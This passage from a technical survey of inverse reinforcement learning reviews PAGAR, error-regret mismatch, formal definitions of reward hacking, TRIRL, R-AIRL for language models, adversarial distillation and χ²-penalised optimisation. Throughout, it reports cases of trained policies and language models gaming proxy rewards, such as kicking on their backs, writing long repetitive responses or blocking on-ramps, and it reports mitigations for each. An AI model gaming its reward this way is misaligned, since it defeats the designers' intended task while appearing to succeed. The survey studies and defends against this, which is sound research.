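Zhou and Li give an example in which IRL chooses a reward that fails this requirement. A policy must visit each of two states, s₂ and s₆, with a probability of at least one half within five steps. Its only meaningful choice is between two actions in the starting state, and it passes if it takes the second action between 50% and about 70% of the time. The learned reward is ω for each visit to s₂ and 1 − ω for each visit to s₆.

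MaxEntIRL chooses the ω that maximises the expert's return minus that of the best competing policy, whose return includes a bonus for randomness. Here that is ω = 1, so visiting s₆ earns no reward. The best policy under this reward always takes the second action, reaches s₆ less than 25% of the time, and fails the task.

If the choice arises only once per episode, no value of ω is aligned, because the expected return changes linearly with the probability of the second action. Either the return is highest when that probability is 0 or 1, and both of those policies fail the task, or it is the same for every policy. The example therefore shows both a fault in how IRL chooses among rewards of this form and a limit of training on any single one of them.

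### Training against a set of rewards

Zhou and Li's remedy is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well and train a policy that does acceptably under all of them. They measure a policy's shortfall under a reward r by its regret:

regret(π, r) = the highest return possible under r − the return of π under r

PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward) looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the set. It trains two policies, an antagonist and a protagonist. The antagonist learns to get the highest return under the current reward, which gives an estimate of the first term of the regret. PAGAR then searches the set for the reward under which the protagonist's regret is largest, and trains the protagonist to reduce that regret.

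For example, suppose a robot can clean one room per day and must clean the kitchen on at least 40% of days and the bedroom on at least 40%. One candidate reward gives 1 for cleaning the kitchen, and another gives 1 for cleaning the bedroom. The best policy under either reward cleans the same room every day, so it fails the task. A policy that splits the days equally succeeds. Its regret is 0.5 under both rewards, which is the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve across the two.

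The result depends on which rewards are in the set. If a third candidate gives 1 for cleaning the attic, the policy with the smallest maximum regret cleans each room a third of the time and fails the task. The designer can use the demonstrations to exclude the attic reward, because an expert who never cleaned the attic gets the lowest possible return under it, but has to decide how poor a fit to tolerate.

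In Zhou and Li's example, this threshold is a minimum value of the IRL objective. The best-fitting reward, ω = 1, scores about 2.8. PAGAR passes the task with any threshold below 1.1, so it succeeds by admitting rewards that fit the demonstrations considerably worse.

The 2023 guarantee against failure requires two main conditions. First, for aligned rewards, the gap between the success and failure bands must be wider than either band. Second, some policy must pass under every aligned reward in the set and have small regret under every misaligned one. A misaligned reward that strongly penalises good behaviour would break the second condition.

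*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) replaces the two bands with a set of acceptable policies. A reward is now aligned if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. With a finite number of policies, the paper's main theorem reduces to a counting argument. If 10 of 1,000 policies are acceptable, an aligned reward ranks those 10 highest. So if at least one candidate reward is aligned, any policy that ranks in the top nine under every candidate must be acceptable.

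A designer usually doesn't know how many policies are acceptable or whether any candidate is aligned. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on training results. This requires some of the knowledge that the demonstrations were supposed to replace, although recognising success is often easier than writing a reward function.

In both papers, Zhou and Li report that PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks and when the environment changed. These results support the training method, but they can't establish that the candidate sets contained aligned rewards, because training against several rewards could help just by making it harder for the policy to exploit errors in any one of them.

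### A small average error and a large loss

Researchers can also judge a learned reward by its average error on a dataset. Nobody can measure this error exactly outside a simulator, and even a very small error would not guarantee a good policy.

Suppose a running robot's true reward is between 0 and 6 per step, and the best runner averages 5.3. The learned reward is exactly right on 99.9% of the data. In the other 0.1%, the robot lies on its back and kicks, which has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 6. The average error is 0.006 per step, or 0.1% of the range. A policy trained thoroughly on the learned reward would lie down and kick for 1,000 steps, for a learned return of 6,000 and a true return of 0.

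Fluri and colleagues gave this problem the name error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. It arises because the average uses the frequencies in the data, whereas the trained policy chooses its own states. If ε is the average error as a share of the reward's range R, and d is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair in the data, the error on any one pair is at most εR / d. With episodes of T steps, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward then satisfies:

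regret ≤ 2 × T × R × ε / d

The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. The bound guarantees a good policy only if the data cover every pair and the error is small enough. With a million equally frequent pairs, keeping the regret below 10% of T × R requires an ε of 0.00000005. Expert demonstrations are less suitable, because experts avoid many of the states where it is most important to check the learned reward.

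Ordinary IRL partly protects against this. If the robot starts lying on its back, the next reward update compares its states with the expert's and lowers the reward for kicking. That protection disappears once the designer freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it.

### Formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy reward could lower the true return. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, and unhackable otherwise.

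In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each cleaned room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room, but hackable if the robot can act randomly. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 but a proxy reward of 0, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

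This is an instance of a general theorem. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Return is linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair, so unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The same holds among nearly optimal policies, because small changes are still possible within that set.

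Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and may be best treated as "auxiliaries to policy learning". They list imitation as a possible alternative to optimising a reward, and advise designers to validate a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a disagreement between two policies that no training run would ever reach, and it counts a tiny loss as much as a disaster. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition with a threshold instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions of some reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a worse true return than the reference policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the second condition as:

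J_r(best policy under the proxy) < J_r(reference policy)

Here J_r is the expected return under the true reward. The kicking robot meets both conditions if the reference policy produced the data. If its true reward on ordinary steps has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is about 0.83 on those data. Yet optimising the learned reward cuts the return from nearly 5,300 to zero.

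### Training again on a frozen reward

These theorems concern what could happen. Ni and colleagues tested what did happen when they froze f-IRL's learned reward and trained a new SAC policy on it from scratch until it converged. They used one expert demonstration per robot and averaged the results over forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon. The table gives returns as a share of the expert's:

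| Robot | Policy trained with the reward | New policy on the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 |

None of the new policies scored much worse than the originals, though some should have if the frozen rewards had contained errors that were easy to exploit. The learned rewards may still be hackable in the strict sense, but ordinary training didn't produce the policies that would show it.

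However, retraining on the same body doesn't show that a reward describes the task, because a reward for reproducing the expert's gait could pass this test as easily as a reward for running. An ant with two disabled legs needs a new gait, so retraining on it can distinguish these rewards. On this ant, f-IRL's reward produced a return of 141, compared with 316 for the true reward.

The learned reward contained something about moving forward, because a copy of the expert's policy failed completely on the disabled ant. But it produced less than half of the return the disabled ant could achieve. In theory, f-IRL recovers the true reward up to a constant when that reward depends only on the state, and a reward recovered that well should have brought the return close to 316. The learned reward may have favoured leg positions that the expert used and the disabled ant couldn't reach, although Ni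 and colleagues did not test this.

### Trust Region IRL

AIRL was also meant to produce reusable rewards. With ideal training, its reward is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking each action. That is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's second absurd explanation, in which a person's goal is to do whatever they do. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) try to learn a reward that a new policy can optimise from any starting point.

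Adversarial methods save time by not fully retraining the policy after each reward update, so their policy is never optimal for the current reward. Diwan and colleagues' method, TRIRL, keeps the two in agreement by correcting the reward afterwards:

1. Train a discriminator to estimate log(p / q), the log-ratio of expert to learner frequencies.
2. Move the reward a fraction ε of the way towards a multiple of that log-ratio.
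3. Train the policy on the new reward, but only within a small distance of the previous policy.
4. Go back to the old reward and repeat the update with a smaller fraction, ε / (1 + η).

The number η measures how strongly the distance limit restricted the policy. If ε is 0.5 and η is 4, the final reward changes by only 0.1. Diwan and colleagues prove that the policy from step 3 is exactly optimal for this final reward when the usual bonus for randomness is included. They also prove that the reverse KL from the expert falls with every round. Both results assume exact calculations, which neural networks only approximate.

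They tested a version of TRIRL whose reward is a weighted sum of learned features. Retraining means training a new policy on the frozen reward, and transfer means doing this in a changed environment: a flipped maze, an ant with shortened, disabled front legs, or a HalfCheetah in a headwind or under Martian gravity. All scores are normalised.

| Task | TRIRL: training | Retraining | Transfer | AIRL: training | Retraining | Transfer |
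|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah, headwind | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah, Mars | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

AIRL's rewards lost most of their value on retraining for every robot, even Hopper, where AIRL had trained the better policy. TRIRL's rewards kept at least about 70% of their value and transferred better than AIRL's in every test, though TRIRL scored only 0.30 under Martian gravity.

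The Ant result looks odd because the reward did better on the disabled body than on the intact one it was learned from. The most likely explanation is that 0.89 is relative to what a disabled ant can achieve, which is much less than an intact ant can. If so, TRIRL's reward did far better than f-IRL's, which produced 45% of the return available from the true reward. But the two teams used different experts and training algorithms, so the comparison is rough. Some of TRIRL's advantage may also come from its reward's simpler form, since a reward with fewer features is less able to encode the expert's particular gait.

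Diwan and colleagues accept that the ambiguity remains, because rewards that produce the same policy in one environment can produce different policies in another. They suggest building prior knowledge into the reward, but demonstrations from several environments would supply evidence instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that such demonstrations can guarantee transfer, even without fully identifying the reward. This holds if the environments' transition matrices, which give the probabilities of moving between states, are linearly independent. For the ant, this would mean recording experts with several bodies, so that a reward tied to one gait could no longer explain all the recordings.

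## Language models trained on rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning also works on text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. The expert demonstrations are written solutions instead of recorded movements. For problems with a definite answer, the return is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the average return is the model's accuracy.

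Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to learn from written solutions, trains the model to predict each token of a solution from the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, which minimises forward KL. The KL for a whole response is the sum of the KLs for its tokens, so small errors add up. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a loss of accuracy below 10 points only when the KL for the whole response is under 0.02 nats, or about 0.00007 nats per token in a 300-token solution.

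SFT also uses only the expert's text, so it doesn't train the model to recover from its own mistakes. In IRL, the model generates its own responses and a discriminator scores them.

### A reward for reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt AIRL to reasoning problems. Their method, R-AIRL, uses a second language model as the discriminator. It gives each token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning, and the token's reward is AIRL's, log D − log(1 − D). The discriminator first trains alone for 250 updates. Then the two models alternate:

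1. The policy writes eight responses to each problem.
2. The program sorts the responses into positive and negative examples and adds the expert's solutions.
3. The discriminator gets three updates on these examples and on stored older ones.
4. Each new response gets the average reward of its tokens.
5. The program subtracts the average score of the eight responses, divides by their standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more likely.

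Step 5 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. If four responses score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their adjusted scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and adding 5 to every token's reward wouldn't change these adjusted scores. The survival bias that affected Walker2d and Hopper therefore can't arise here just from the sign of the reward.

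A discriminator that only compared the expert's text with the model's could rely on writing style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also count a model's response as a positive example if its final answer matches the expert's. The negative examples are responses with a different answer and expert solutions to which they added errors, such as a flipped plus sign. As a result, the reward no longer measures only closeness to the expert.

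Adding the answer comparison raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 31% to 56%. It also raised the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47, and the inserted errors raised it further to 0.54. But when the expert's answer is right, checking for agreement is the same as checking for correctness. R-AIRL is therefore partly an answer checker, and it would be hard to apply to essays or other work without a short final answer.

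The main experiments add two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro (many subjects) and MedReason (medicine). In the sparse version, the discriminator scores only the last token, and that score counts for the whole response. It scores every 15th token in the interval version and every token in the dense version. The last column gives accuracy after reinforcement learning with a direct check of the answer.

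| Problems | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
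| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparse version beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, but only the GSM8K gains are clearly larger than the margins of error. The direct answer check beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine. The comparison leaves out the models' accuracy before training. The models could already follow instructions, and fine-tuning such a model on short human solutions can make it worse, so part of R-AIRL's gain over SFT on GSM8K may come from SFT having made the models worse.

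### How well the reward separates right from wrong

Fanconi and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the figure ranged from 60% to 86%, depending on the problems and the version.

A reward that separated answers better didn't necessarily produce a better model. The 86% came from the dense reward for Llama3.1-8B on MedReason, where the trained model did worse than SFT. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the dense reward separated answers slightly better than the other two versions, at 71%, but produced by far the worst model. These comparisons are rough if each figure comes from a different model's responses, but they agree with the error-regret mismatch described earlier.

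The reward was more useful for choosing among finished responses. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was on GSM8K, where the failed dense model rose from 38.4% to 55.7% but remained well below SFT.

The dense reward could also help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues altered one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. The fall came within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had trained on errors of the same kinds, so real mistakes may be harder to find.

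In some runs, the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting gain in correct answers. Something similar happened on Walker2d. Fanconi and colleagues call this "reward–task decoupling" and found it more often with denser rewards. They suspect that judging every token multiplies the discriminator's mistakes. They also kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy from each run, which a designer without an answer key couldn't do, so the table above may not show all of the decline.

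To counter reward hacking, they used the stored examples, updated the discriminator three times per policy update, and limited the size of each token's reward. They tested only the reward limit separately, on a smaller model. That model's accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% whatever the limit, and was 58% with no limit.

### A fixed discriminator and an updated one

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher, provides a more direct test of updating the discriminator. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) train students on responses from GPT-5-Chat, whose token probabilities are not available. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator to score the teacher's response above the student's, using the same pairwise formula as T-REX. The student's reward is the discriminator's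 score for its whole response.

For comparison, a discriminator was trained on the responses of a student trained by SFT, then frozen. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning using the frozen discriminator's score, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. When the discriminator was updated during reinforcement learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

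A later theorem helps explain the difference. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal score is again the logarithm of a ratio, here the teacher's probability of a response divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. A frozen discriminator estimates this ratio for the student as it was before reinforcement learning. If neither that student nor the teacher wrote many 1,300-token responses, the discriminator had little data for learning how to score them. An updated discriminator is trained on the long responses as soon as the student starts writing them, and can learn to score them lower.

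Ni and colleagues used frozen f-IRL rewards to train new robot policies without this kind of failure. One possible reason is that f-IRL had corrected its rewards against a long series of policies, while the frozen discriminator here had been trained against only one student.

Response length still drifted with the updated discriminator. On the main test set, the Qwen students averaged 414 to 439 tokens, 26% to 33% more than the teacher, and the Llama students averaged 372 and 395. Ye and colleagues explain that GAD keeps the original model's response length. This fits most results on the other test sets, but on the main one the original models averaged only 322 to 345 tokens. Ye and colleagues also excluded checkpoints whose responses were too long, so the drift during training may have been larger.

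The extra length makes the quality scores harder to interpret, because a language model used as a judge may prefer longer answers. GPT-4o gave the 7B Qwen student 50.8 after GAD, compared with 49.2 after SFT and 48.7 before training. Human raters also chose GAD's responses more than half the time in almost all comparisons, so length bias in GPT-4o can't fully explain the higher score.

### Adversarial distillation in 2026

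Updating the discriminator only on the latest student's responses can make it worse at recognising earlier faults. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from roughly the last 16 steps. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal scores for A and B differ by log 16, or 2.77. If recent students gave each answer half the time, mixing in their responses reduces the difference to 2.01, so the reward depends less on any one version of the student.

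This raised scores by 1 to 2 points over GAD across two student models and three judge models. In the most closely examined run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. The gains are small and all the judges were language models, but scores improved in all 24 comparisons.

A discriminator can also tell the teacher's responses from the student's but rank the student's responses poorly. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a given average student score, GAD's discriminator loss is lowest when all the student's responses to a prompt have the same score. But GRPO learns only from the differences between those scores, and it rescales them. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce the same update as 4, 2, 2 and 0, so tiny scoring errors can affect training as much as real differences in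 quality.

In one full run of GAD, the discriminator's scores within about 15% of the groups of responses had a spread less than a quarter of the overall spread. Cui, Zhu and colleagues add a penalty that spreads the scores out. It reduced this share to under 2%, and they report consistent gains over GAD. But the penalty adds no information about quality, so if the discriminator can't distinguish better responses from worse ones, spreading the scores only makes an arbitrary ranking look more decisive.

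Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, give the clearest case of an objective that improved while the output got worse. They used no discriminator, because the teacher's token probabilities were available. The student writes a response and then reduces the reverse KL from the teacher at each token. They compared two pairs of models on competition maths problems:

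| | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Second teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss converged equally smoothly for both pairs. The second student became slightly more accurate, but nearly all its responses continued until the program cut them off. Even before training, the second teacher's feedback favoured the student's long, repetitive responses, although the teacher rarely wrote such text itself.

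The formula suggests why repetitive responses can score well. Each token's score is log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability), which on average can't exceed zero. Once a response is stuck in a loop, both models can predict the next token almost with certainty, so its score is close to zero. If ordinary text averages −0.3 per token, a response with 1,000 ordinary tokens and 7,000 repeated ones averages about −0.04. The teacher's probabilities measure how well a token continues the text so far, even if the teacher would never have generated that text.

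Cui, Yan and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving cut-off responses out of training, which raised average accuracy by about 3 points. Starting with SFT also helped, because the student then wrote fewer bad responses from the start.

### Closeness to data as a guard on another reward

In all these methods, similarity to the expert is at least part of the goal, but it can also constrain a learner that has a different goal. In robot control, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that a discriminator's reward can be unreliable far from the demonstrations. They therefore also train the robot to keep its actions close to those of a model of the expert in each state the robot visits.

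Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, use a discriminator to keep a model from exploiting its task reward. The model plays chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes come next. The task reward comes from networks that score how well the chords and melody fit together, plus penalties for faults such as long silences. When trained on this reward alone, the model repeats a few safe chords.

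They add GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that chords come from a collection of songs rather than from the model. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the model, they update it after a warm-up period only when this reward has averaged more than 1 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so these updates happen only when the discriminator tends to mistake the model's chords for chords from the collection.

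| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Task reward, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Task reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns. The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it significantly higher for speed of adaptation and their sense of control than an earlier system without a discriminator.

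All the reinforcement learning runs in the table already had a KL penalty for moving away from a supervised model. Wu, Brade and colleagues conclude that this penalty is not enough, but its weight was only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have helped more.

Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase diversity. Without the penalties for faults, the discriminator did not stop the model from producing invalid chord sequences that exploited the remaining rewards.

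### A guarantee for an imperfect reward

*Correlated Proxies* gives a mathematical reason to stay close to known behaviour. It starts from the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, or base policy, in its definition of reward hacking. It then measures how far a new policy has moved with the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ q × (q / b) − 1

Here b is the base policy's occupancy measure and q is the new policy's. The main theorem gives a minimum for the change in average true reward:

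true gain ≥ (1 / r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the theorem allows the true reward to fall by 0.25.

The theorem suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). For the robot that learned to lie on its back and kick, r was about 0.83 and kicking made up 0.1% of the data. A policy that always kicks has a χ² of 999, so the penalty is about 5.3 per step. This penalty cuts the policy's score from 6 to 0.7, well below the original runner's 5.3.

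The guarantee requires a positive correlation, and the new policy must visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits. Even then, it doesn't ensure that any policy will improve on the base policy. In practice, a discriminator has to estimate q / b, and an overconfident discriminator can badly distort the penalty, as with forward KL in f-IRL.

Chatbot training usually penalises the KL divergence between the new and original models' action probabilities, rather than the difference in their occupancy. The two penalties are equivalent for a single response to a prompt if the whole response counts as one action, but they can differ greatly over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses kept the action probabilities close to the base policy's but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

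The experiments compare true rewards under the different penalties (higher is better):

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
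| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy optimised on the proxy without a penalty performed worse than the base policy. In traffic control, where the proxy was average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move freely. Policies trained with the χ² penalty on occupancy performed better than the base policy in all five tasks.

These results use the penalty weight that performed best on the true reward. A designer who follows the theorem must instead estimate r, which requires true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour. In the chatbot test, the "true" reward was itself a larger learned model, which a policy could also exploit with enough training.
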